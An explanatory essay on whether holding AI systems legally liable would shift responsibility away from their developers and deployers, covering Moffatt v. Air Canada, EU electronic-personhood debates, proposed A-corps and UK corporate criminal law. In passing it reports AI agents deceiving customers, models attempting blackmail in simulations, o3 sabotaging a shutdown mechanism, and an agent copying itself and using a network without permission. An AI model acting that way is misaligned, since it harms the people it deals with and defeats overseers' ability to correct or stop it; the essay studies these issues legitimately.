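# Could holding AI systems responsible create accountability gaps for their developers?

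## What it means to hold an AI system responsible

When an AI system harms someone, courts today look for a person or company to hold responsible. Some lawyers and legislators have proposed holding the AI system itself at least partly responsible, much as a company is responsible in its own name for what its staff do. Critics reply that this would give the companies that build and run such systems less reason to make them safe. The idea came up in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a plane fare before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

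Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund. The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This was Rivers's interpretation, and the airline employee who handled this small claim may not have meant to go that far. Rivers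 rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for the whole website. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

If the argument had succeeded, Moffatt could have claimed only against the chatbot, which owns nothing, while Air Canada, the only party able to correct the chatbot, would not have been liable. That would have been an accountability gap, in which nobody who could prevent or repair a harm has to answer for it. Air Canada was the deployer, the company that puts an AI system to use. A deployer often gets the underlying model from the developer, or lab, that trained it. Displacement occurs when these companies and their people bear less liability or blame because some of it has fallen on the AI system.

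For now, the law leaves little room for holding an AI system responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has addressed the question, it classifies AI systems as objects. When an object does harm, the law either attributes the harm to a person or company, for instance through product liability, or treats it as an act of God. Even old American lawsuits against things treated them as objects. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, nobody held the wine at fault. Such lawsuits gave a court power over property whose owner was absent or unknown.

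### Blame, damages, punishment and personhood

"Holding an AI responsible" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Holding an AI system responsible can mean blaming it morally, that is, treating it as a proper object of resentment or censure. This does not require a court. The system loses nothing by being blamed, but the company that made it may still benefit if customers and jurors direct some of their anger at the system instead of the company.

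In civil liability, a court orders the wrongdoer to pay damages. Chesterman (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that this works only if the wrongdoer can own property. A central fund could pay on the AI system's behalf, but the scheme would then amount to compulsory insurance, and the AI system's role in it would be a formality.

Criminal punishment usually requires both a guilty act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. Chesterman sees little reason to doubt that a state could prosecute an AI system once it had given the system a legal status like a company's. The state could fine it, revoke its licence or, in an extreme case, destroy it. It is less clear what this would achieve. Fines deter companies because human managers respond to them. A fine would change an AI system's conduct only if the system pursued economic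 gain and was indifferent to the criminal law as such. Retraining might also change its conduct, but the developer would have to do it. A regulator can take a dangerous system out of use by recalling it or revoking a licence, without a criminal conviction.

Legal personhood is a separate idea. It is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, such as owning property and being open to lawsuits. Companies have it, but an entity can also have it without being a candidate for punishment, as a river in New Zealand does. Alexander and colleagues separate persons that the law creates, such as companies, from persons that it recognises because of what they are, such as human beings. Proposals to make AI systems pay for harm are mostly modelled on companies. One example is the A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through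 many actions of its own choosing, with little human direction.) Personhood would let an AI agent hold assets and be sued. But displacement does not depend on personhood, since Air Canada tried to shift responsibility onto its chatbot although the chatbot was not a legal person.

In each of these senses, an AI system can be held responsible instead of its developer or deployer, which is exclusive liability, or in addition to them, with their own liability unchanged, which is additive liability. Rivers took Air Canada to be arguing for exclusive liability. Under an additive rule, Moffatt would have had two parties to claim from and could hardly have been worse off.

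Holding an AI system responsible would immediately create an accountability gap if liability were exclusive to the system and it had no money. It is an open question whether a gap would also arise under additive liability, where the developer remains liable too. Such a rule could leave the developer's legal liability unchanged but still reduce what the developer bears in practice, for example if prosecutors pursued the AI system instead because it was an easier target.

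### An older gap

Philosophers used the term "responsibility gap" in a different sense well before anyone proposed suing a chatbot. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. Under this principle, responsibility for ordinary machines is clear. The operator is responsible for what the machine does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

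Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office elevator that continually adapts to the flow of passengers and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. Some errors were inevitable because the manufacturer chose a method that learns by trial and error, but the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

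Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of the dangers, but he sets this aside as a separate point. In negligence law, it is close to the main point. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a company that deploys one ought to expect that it may do something unexpected, and cannot use surprise as a defence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Blycha and colleagues date to 16 November 2026, likewise concerns the developer's own conduct. After alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Chesterman, too,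 thinks that accountability gaps are "often overstated". Matthias's argument is stronger for crimes that require intent, because a company can foresee that an agent may misbehave without intending it to.

Displacement would create an accountability gap in a different way. Somebody could have prevented the harm and would have to answer for it under the present rules, but escapes because lawmakers, courts or the public hold the AI system responsible instead. Matthias's gap is often a reason for blaming the machine, whereas this one would result from blaming it. If Matthias is right about a given case and no human is answerable, blaming the AI system relieves nobody of responsibility. Displacement requires a person or company that would otherwise be responsible, so the weaker Matthias's argument is in a given case, the more reason there is to worry about displacement.

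### The quarrel over electronic persons

The worry about displacement became a public dispute in Europe. Delvaux's draft report for the European Parliament, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it did, a phrase that allows for either additive or exclusive liability. As the Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) noted, the draft also explicitly proposed that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear.

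The version that passed, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), was more careful. It reversed the draft's formula, so that a robot's greater autonomy or longer training meant *more* responsibility for its trainer. It added that for the present a human, not a robot, had to be responsible. Electronic personhood remained as the last of six options for the European Commission to study. Under that option, the most sophisticated robots might "in the long run" become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Another option, which bears on displacement at least as directly, would have allowed limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. That would have capped what companies owe without making any machine a person.

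In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing a legal status of electronic person for robots. The letter called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). The signatories objected to a picture of robots drawn from science fiction, among other things, but their most relevant complaint here was about manufacturers. Nathalie Nevejans, the French law lecturer behind the letter, told Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, that "we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers". The roboticist Noel Sharkey suspected that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility in this way.

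Supporters, including some manufacturers, answered that robots would be legal persons only in the way companies already are, with compulsory insurance to pay victims. The Milan lawyer Stefania Lucchetti argued, as Matthias had, that holding manufacturers and owners liable would stop working once robots were fully autonomous. Delvaux told Delcker that she was not sure personhood was a good idea and had mainly wanted a debate.

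Much of this quarrel was about whether an electronic person "responsible for making good any damage" would be the only one responsible or one defendant among several, which the resolution left open. Nevejans's objection is plainly correct if the electronic person alone is responsible. If others can be held responsible too, the objection needs a further argument. Chesterman supplies part of one by arguing that once electronic persons exist, people and companies have an incentive to move their risks onto them. Investors already use companies in this way, and the law allows it because limited liability (owners lose no more than they invested) encourages investment. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, but they rarely do, and they may have no rule for doing so with an unfamiliar kind of legal person. The International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up with its own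 legal personality, collapsed in the 1980s with debts it could not pay. The House of Lords rejected its creditors' claims against the member states because the creditors' contracts were with the Council.

### The argument, and a lender's sales agent

Stated as premises, the argument for an accountability gap is short.

- **Premise 1:** Responsibility that falls on an AI system reduces what its developer and deployer bear.
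- **Premise 2:** The AI system cannot pay for harm, or be deterred from causing it, as they can.
- **Conclusion:** Developers and deployers will take less care, and more harm will go unrepaired.

Premise 1 is true by definition if liability is exclusive. If liability is additive, it is an empirical claim about how prosecutors, judges, companies and the public behave. Legislators can also make it false in part, as California did with AB 316, which stops companies from using the defense that their AI acted on its own. Premise 2 could change too, because a legislature could require an AI agent to hold assets or insurance. That would help victims, but it would make the developer careful only if the developer's own costs, such as its insurance premiums, rose with the harm. The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that companies take care because they expect to pay when things go wrong.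 They have other reasons to take care, such as keeping their customers, and how much liability adds to these is an empirical question.

Suppose a lender uses a lab's model to power a sales agent and tells the agent to raise sales. The agent finds that lying to customers raises sales, so it lies to them, and they lose $10 million. No human at the lender or the lab intended the lies or knew about them.

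This is harder than Moffatt's case. Moffatt had to show only that Air Canada had been careless, whereas fraud normally requires someone who knew that the statements were false, and here the only candidate is the agent. Responsibility could pass from the two companies to the agent by four routes:

- **Attribution of guilt.** The law usually finds a company guilty of a crime like fraud by way of a guilty human being. If the agent did the lying, and the law treats it as a separate wrongdoer, there may be no guilt left to attribute to the lender or the lab.
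- **Money.** A court could order the agent to repay the $10 million. If it holds $50,000, the customers lose nearly everything, unless they can still collect from the companies.
- **Prosecution.** A prosecutor with limited time might accept a conviction of the agent and leave alone the managers who set its sales target and never looked at how it was meeting it.
- **Public blame.** Customers, jurors and voters might conclude that the AI did it, and think less about who put it to work.

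## The case for making AI agents answerable

The lender's managers asked their agent to increase sales, not to lie. To catch the lies, they would have had to read everything the agent told customers, which would have cost much of what the agent saved. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) base the fullest case for direct liability on this difficulty of monitoring agents. They agree that the law must hold the people who make and use AI agents to account, but they expect this to address only a small share of the harm agents will cause.

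Some of the obstacles are practical, since the responsible human may be dead, abroad, impossible to trace or too poor to pay the damages a court could award. Arbel and colleagues think there is a deeper problem, which remains even when the defendant is in court and can pay. They ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee murdered someone and the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. Wal-Mart can screen and supervise its staff, but it cannot read their minds or watch them constantly. The employee knows about the plan and can prevent the murder by not committing it. The law therefore threatens both with liability. Arbel and colleagues want the law to have the same choice with AI agents and to hold them liable "either in addition to or instead of their principals".

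The comparison works only if an AI agent has something like aims of its own. Arbel and colleagues mean this purely as a description of behaviour and take no position on consciousness. They say an agent's aims come from its training data, further training for good conduct and for problem-solving, the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the situation it is working in. These sources are vague and often conflict, so the resulting aims do not exactly match what anyone wanted. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which leading models, given conflicting goals, sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked private information.

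But a developer has more control over its model than Wal-Mart or any other employer has over its staff. It creates the model, shapes its behaviour in training and can change every copy at once. The developer could also test, before selling the model, whether it lies to customers when told to raise sales. So the lender's case is a weaker example for Arbel and colleagues than it first appears. Their argument is strongest for conduct that careful training, testing and affordable supervision would all have missed.

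### Thin and thick identity

Before a court can hold anyone liable, it has to know which AI agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, which is a federal crime. The assistant's inquiry leads to an AI agent that nobody claims, and some of the other AI agents involved no longer exist.

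"Thin" identity ties an agent's act to a human. Without that link, a court cannot ask whether a human was negligent. Users and developers have a motive to keep their agents hard to trace, because being linked to an agent's act could get them sued. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identification to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Thin identification helps hold humans accountable without requiring anyone to sue an AI system.

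"Thick" identity means telling the agents themselves apart, so that a penalty reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world that always blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins share the same goals and do not care who achieves them, Anna will willingly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and a court would have to punish both to deter either. AI agents could resemble the twins in either case. Two copies of one model may work toward the same goal or compete, and agents built on different companies' models may act as a single agent.

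### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that would give the agents inside it reason to organise themselves into a single unit. They do not try to work out where one agent ends and another begins. The lender's owners could set up an A-corp for the sales agent.

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. A public registry gives it an identification number and stores the key for checking its digital signature.
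2. The owners put assets into the A-corp, which can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. They give an AI manager a private key, with which it can commit the A-corp to any lawful act.
3. The manager can hand out narrower permissions. One copy might read customers' files but spend nothing, while another might spend up to $100.
4. Every act carries a digital certificate, which customers and banks check against the registry. In law, an act with a certificate is the A-corp's own, and without a certificate the A-corp has done nothing. It cannot plead that a subordinate agent exceeded its authority, because the law does not recognise any such agent.
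5. If the agent defrauds customers, they sue the A-corp and the court can take its assets. The certificates show which key authorised the sales, and the registry shows who the owners are.

These steps provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's ownership of assets. An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and it cannot run at all without computing power. A manager that gives its key to an agent with different goals may see that agent spend the assets on its own projects, or commit wrongs for which the A-corp has to pay. A competent manager would therefore give wide powers only to agents whose goals it had reason to trust. A-corps whose managers misjudge this will waste their assets, become unable to buy computing power and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent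 goals, which would give courts an entity to hold responsible without anyone having to count the agents inside it.

They doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. A business can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no such choice. They think the law should eventually require credentials from any AI agent that takes significant actions in public, and require businesses to check them.

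### What owners and developers would still owe

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for an A-corp's owners. They point to existing rules under which humans would owe more than their stake:

- Courts could "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally, if the A-corp had too little capital, if the owners mixed its assets with their own, or if they used it to hide a fraud.
- Humans who authorise an A-corp to negotiate for them would be bound by the ordinary law of agency.
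- Humans who directly instruct an A-corp to do wrong would get no protection from it.
- Anyone who negligently or intentionally creates a harmful AI system would remain liable, perhaps criminally, and could not use the A-corp as a defence.

The rule on creating harmful systems preserves negligence claims against developers, so for them the scheme is additive. (Arbel and colleagues do not discuss whether a developer would also be strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, for a defective product.)

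The scheme is partly exclusive for owners, because the A-corp's liability can replace their own. On the reasoning in Moffatt's case, a company that runs an agent as part of its own business is liable for carelessness to the full extent of its assets. Moving the same agent into an A-corp that holds $50,000 would limit the owners' exposure to $50,000, unless the victims could use one of the exceptions. The lender's customers probably could, because the agent was selling loans on the lender's behalf. A stranger harmed by an A-corp that traded on its own account would find it harder, and might have to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil and hold the owners liable.

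Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this. If no human could practicably have prevented the harm, making a human pay deters nobody and may be unfair. Limited liability would also encourage people to register their agents instead of running them anonymously. The deterrence argument is incomplete, because an owner who cannot supervise an agent can still decide not to deploy it, or give it less dangerous work. Arbel and colleagues accept that a legislature could remove limited liability if experience showed that it protected owners too much. An A-corp with unlimited liability would still make agents traceable without reducing its owners' liability.

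Delaware is considering a similar form, the Artificial Intelligence Company. Under a supervised trial scheme, it would give an AI agent a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued, according to Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026). James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the plan, TechSpot reports in *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer argued that the plan would help human owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by their AI, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica report.

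### Ownerless agents and holding companies

Holding an AI agent directly liable is easiest to defend when there is no owner left to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, the victim has no defendant. Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, find a precedent in maritime law. A court can arrest a ship whose owner is distant or hidden behind shell companies, and can sell the ship or its cargo if the owner does not come forward and settle the claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. Nobody has to believe that the ship or the agent is to blame.

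Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. They model this on property, where someone can have the right to farm a field but not to sell it. An AI agent could likewise be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it was conscious.

When an agent's owner really has gone, holding the agent liable does not displace anyone else's liability. But arresting a ship works partly because ships are valuable and their owners want them back, whereas an agent's software is easy to copy and its capital may be small. Owners might also abandon dangerous agents on purpose if the agents then became liable in their place, so a rule for ownerless agents would need to keep former owners liable for releasing them.

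*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure of two ordinary companies that aims to keep a human in charge from the start. An AI system runs the operating company day to day. This company can own assets and make contracts, but only for purposes written into its articles of association. A holding company controlled by a natural person owns and directs the operating company, can veto its decisions and shut the system down, and bears "ultimate legal liability". Brensing also proposes quarterly public reports, annual outside audits and automatic suspension if the operating company breaks the criminal law. A pilot using a company in Cyprus is in development.

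Brensing takes seriously the objection that AI personhood would let companies shift responsibility onto machines, but replies that it applies to schemes that replace human accountability, whereas this proposal adds to it. But Brensing's account of how a victim would reach the humans relies on courts piercing the corporate veil, which they do only in exceptional cases. If the holding company had guaranteed the operating company's debts, victims could claim against it without that remedy. The natural person in control would be behind a second company, so victims would have a second veil to pierce. The structure gives a human the power to stop the system, but that human would not necessarily pay for the harm.

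### Wrongs that no individual committed

These proposals treat liability as a way to prevent or repair harm. Philosophers have a separate argument, developed for companies, that blaming only individuals can leave no one responsible for part of a wrong. Philip Pettit makes this argument in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He considers an agent fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and can act on that judgement. Some organised groups meet all three conditions, and their decisions can differ from those of their members.

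An example from Pettit's work on group decisions shows how this can happen. Three people who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work and whether they can bear the cost, and they agree to adopt the measure if all three answers are yes.

| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable cost? | Adopt it? |
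|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second owner | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third owner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the agreed rule |

The firm adopts a measure that every owner thinks it should reject. The result here is harmless, but if a decision made this way injured an outsider, each owner could truthfully say they had judged against it. Members may also have acted under pressure or in excusable ignorance. In such cases, the blame the individuals deserve may add up to less than the wrong the group did, and Pettit would hold the group responsible for the shortfall. Otherwise, he warns, people could set up companies specifically to do harm for which none of them was fully responsible.

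Christian List extends this reasoning to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the world, and List tentatively argues that some AI systems could, like companies, qualify as responsible agents. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. Who was answerable would then be settled before the system began work. The lender's agent would not need to be a moral agent if the lender had already accepted liability for it.

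In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), Manuel Velasquez argues that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out with their own body, and that a company has no body except those of its people. Velasquez also warns that people who have blamed the company tend to stop there, so the individuals who did wrong stay in their jobs and can do it again, while shareholders and staff who had no part in it bear part of the fine.

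The argument about bodies does not apply well to AI agents, since no human spoke or wrote the lies to the lender's customers. Velasquez's practical warning easily applies, because an AI agent adds another candidate for blame between the victim and the managers. Pettit answers that a group's responsibility does not excuse its members, who are still responsible for how they designed the group's procedures and for what they did to carry out its decisions. This seems right in principle, and it supports additive liability. But Velasquez's warning is about what people do after they have found someone to blame, which we cannot settle by appealing to a principle.

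### Does an AI agent have anything to lose?

If penalties do not change what AI agents do, suing them only collects money, which insurance could provide without making any agent a defendant. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already adapt to obstacles and costs, for example by switching tools or moving a slow task to a faster computer, and that a legal penalty is one more cost. Their online simulation lets readers watch language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. This is some evidence that models can take account of penalties they are told about, but an agent in the middle of a sales task may still ignore a lawsuit that nobody has mentioned.

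Another difficulty is that the lender's agent is trying to raise sales now, while a court might take years to order repayment. By then that copy of the agent will have stopped running, and the lender may be using a different model. Losing assets matters to an agent only if its goals extend past the judgment. Arbel and colleagues answer that the A-corp outlives the agents inside it, so a manager with lasting goals would protect the A-corp's assets.

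This answer requires managers that value resources and plan far ahead, and AI safety researchers consider those traits dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a capable agent may try to acquire them or resist being switched off. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument builds on this idea, and they propose using the agent's need for resources to control it. But a developer that trained an agent to be indifferent to money and to its own survival would make it safer in one respect and harder to deter.

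The agent's control over the assets is also weak. Arbel and colleagues note that owners who disliked how an agent was using an A-corp's assets could take them all out as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might let its agents spend some of the money on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary. Without an arrangement like this, a court that seized the assets would mainly be taking the owners' money, which could still deter the owners but would do little to deter the agent.

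Copying makes deterrence harder still. Arbel and colleagues discuss an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a form of self-interest to their copies, although a response to a change in a prompt's wording is weak evidence of a stable trait. They say that an A-corp would work whether or not models do this, as long as all the copies were inside it, because the copies would lose the same assets. But a developer may sell one model to thousands of businesses, each with its own A-corp. If the copies shared a goal, taking one A-corp's assets would barely set back that goal. The owners could also start another A-corp with a fresh copy of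 the same model. Registration fees and new capital would make this costly, but the model would behave as before unless its developer retrained it.

An A-corp that keeps paying damages will eventually run out of money, so selection works even if no agent is deterred. But Arbel and colleagues expect part of the improvement to come from developers, who would build models less likely to ruin an A-corp, and from users, who would learn which models to choose. Both groups would be reacting to their own losses, so this part of the mechanism works only if they bear enough of the cost of harm, and it weakens the more limited liability protects them.

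### The rights that come with liability

An AI agent can pay damages only if it can own property, and some critics object to giving it even that right. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they were, they would not have the right kind of consciousness for human-like personhood. They also oppose giving AI systems the more limited personhood that companies have, which at least four US states already rule out for AI. They think granting AI almost any right would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that takes power away from humans.

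Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI system running a company would in effect have all the rights companies have acquired over the centuries, including the right to spend money to influence elections. AI systems can also plead for further rights themselves, while companies need people to speak for them. Hoel's argument directly challenges Arbel and colleagues, who answer fears of AI dominance by pointing out that governments could tax A-corps and human voters could restrict them. That safeguard would be less secure if A-corps could pay for political campaigns.

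Leibo and colleagues' approach suggests a compromise in which an AI agent could own property but not spend it on politics. Courts might not let a legislature grant one right without the other. AI companies already invoke free speech when people sue them, as Schneier (2026) describes in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. When a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, the company argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. It also argued that it was a service, not a product, so product liability did not apply. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument.

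Hoel also argues that giving AI rights inherently means a loss of human control, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Alexander and Simon (2026), however, argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if some future AI systems had the rights of natural persons, US law would still allow a mandatory off-switch, as long as it suspended the system reversibly, saved its state and was subject to regular review. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. An A-corp would have far fewer rights than a natural person, so if Alexander and Simon are correct, its legal status alone should not prevent a government from suspending a dangerous agent. Their argument does not address political spending.

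The two camps are close on identification. Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to control AI systems, the systems to be registered, and their decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability. That would provide much of what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, without letting an AI agent own anything.

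## Company guilt through senior managers

Supporters of suing AI agents mostly expect the companies behind them to remain liable too. In criminal law, a company can be liable only if it is guilty, and a company has no mind with which to know or intend anything. For crimes that require mens rea, English courts deal with this through the identification doctrine, under which a company is guilty only if a person who counts as its directing mind is guilty. Lord Reid gave the classic explanation in the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971):

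1. A living person can know, intend or be careless. A company can do none of these things itself, so it "must act through living persons".
2. Some of these people act *as* the company, not merely for it. Within their area of responsibility, their mind is the company's mind and their guilt is its guilt.
3. They are normally the board of directors, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers.
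4. People who carry out orders from above are only the company's servants, even if they have some discretion. Their guilt is not the company's.
5. The board can put someone in its own place by giving them full discretion to act without instructions. Within those limits, that person also acts as the company.

Finding a company guilty through its senior managers differs from vicarious liability, where an employer answers for a wrong that somebody else committed. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, traces the senior-manager rule to the moral principle that courts should not punish one person for another's crime. Directors are moral agents, so tying the company's guilt to theirs gives the company the same protection.

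### How Tesco escaped a £25 fine

In September 1969 a Tesco store in Northwich was advertising Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d, a shilling off. The specially marked packets ran out one evening, and an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones at 3s 11d without telling the store manager, Mr Clement. The next morning Clement recorded that all special offers were "O.K." without checking the shelf. Thomas Coane, a pensioner, could find only the ordinary packets, paid the full price and complained. Magistrates fined Tesco £25 and costs.

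The offence did not require mens rea, but the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 gave Tesco a defence if it could show both that the offence was due to "the act or default of another person" (or to certain other causes) and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco named Clement as the other person. The prosecution argued that Clement, who managed 60 staff, was senior enough to count as the company itself, so his carelessness was Tesco's. The Lords disagreed because Clement answered to a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and finally the board, which had not handed its own functions to him. Tesco also had a proper system of training and supervision, so it was not guilty.

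The prosecution's barrister had warned the Lords that this result would mean "one law for the rich and another for the poor". The barrister's example was three supermarkets in neighbouring towns, each with 60 staff. An individual owner runs the first, a managing director runs the second for a small company, and Tesco owns the third. If the person in charge of each shop made Clement's mistake, the first two businesses would be guilty and Tesco would not.

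Six weeks after the judgment, an MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, complained in the House of Commons that nobody had expected the Act to let a large company escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister, Mr Ridley, replied that prosecutors should pursue the guilty person and not "anyone handy". Another MP, J. T. Price, objected that the main culprits might escape if prosecutors always went after the person at the scene. People now have the same worry about AI agents.

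*Tesco* is a mild example, because the magistrates found that the company had been careful. The doctrine is more troubling for crimes like fraud, where the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. If no director is dishonest, the company is not guilty of fraud, even if the directors supervised their staff badly.

Large companies proved very hard to convict of such crimes. Horder describes *R v Andrews Weatherfoil*, in which the Court of Appeal quashed a company's conviction for corruption and held that not every "high executive" could make a company guilty. A prosecution of Barclays failed in 2018 because board committees had authority over the deal in question. The bank's chief executive and chief financial officer therefore did not count as its directing mind, according to a law firm's briefing, smb.london's *Taxi for “directing mind and will”! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026).

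### From *Meridian* to senior managers

Judges had tried to loosen the doctrine well before the Barclays case. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council heard an appeal from New Zealand about a Hong Kong investment company. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a colleague had improperly used funds it managed to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required the investment company to disclose the stake once it knew about it, but its board and managing director did not know. The Privy Council held that Koo's knowledge was the investment company's knowledge, whether or not he was its directing mind, because the company had authorised him to buy shares and the disclosure law would not have achieved its purpose if his knowledge did not count.

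In *Meridian*, Lord Hoffmann reasoned that no single test works for every law. If the usual rules would defeat a law that Parliament meant to apply to companies, the court must work out from the law's wording and purpose whose act or state of mind should count as the company's. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), he ended the "canonical status" of the phrase "directing mind and will". But *Meridian* was not a criminal prosecution, and the court applied *Tesco* in the Barclays case.

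Parliament then changed the rule. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, that a "senior manager" committed while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Horder thinks *Andrews Weatherfoil* would probably end in a conviction under this test. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced section 196 and applied the same test to all offences. A senior manager is "an individual who plays a significant role in" deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them.

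Section 250 is broad in most respects. It applies to companies of any size, including foreign ones, with a narrow exception for conduct entirely outside the UK. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a good compliance programme is no defence, and that a company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its manager's crime. Horder's *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025) objects that, under the bill's version of the rule, a company could be guilty of speeding because a senior manager drove too fast to a meeting. Absurdly, it could also be guilty of bigamy if a married manager went through a wedding with a business rival to bring two firms together.

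The section is also additive. The company "also commits the offence", so the manager remains guilty too.

### When only the agent knows

Suppose the lender's head of sales runs a substantial part of its business but is not a director. Whether the lender was guilty of fraud would depend on the rule in force and what the head of sales knew.

| Rule | Whose guilt counts | Head of sales knew of the lies and let them continue | No human knew |
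|---|---|---|---|
| *Tesco* (1971) | Directors, and anyone to whom they gave full discretion | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Meridian* (1995) | Whoever Parliament meant the particular law to cover | Uncertain | Probably not guilty |
| 2023 Act | Senior managers, for economic crimes | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 2026 Act | Senior managers, for all crimes | Guilty | Not guilty |

The reforms make the lender much easier to convict if its head of sales was dishonest. They seem to make no difference if the agent alone knew, because section 250 applies only when a senior manager commits an offence. This is an inference from the Act's wording, and no court has ruled on it. Osborne Clarke reported in July 2026 that prosecutors had not brought a case even under the 2023 test.

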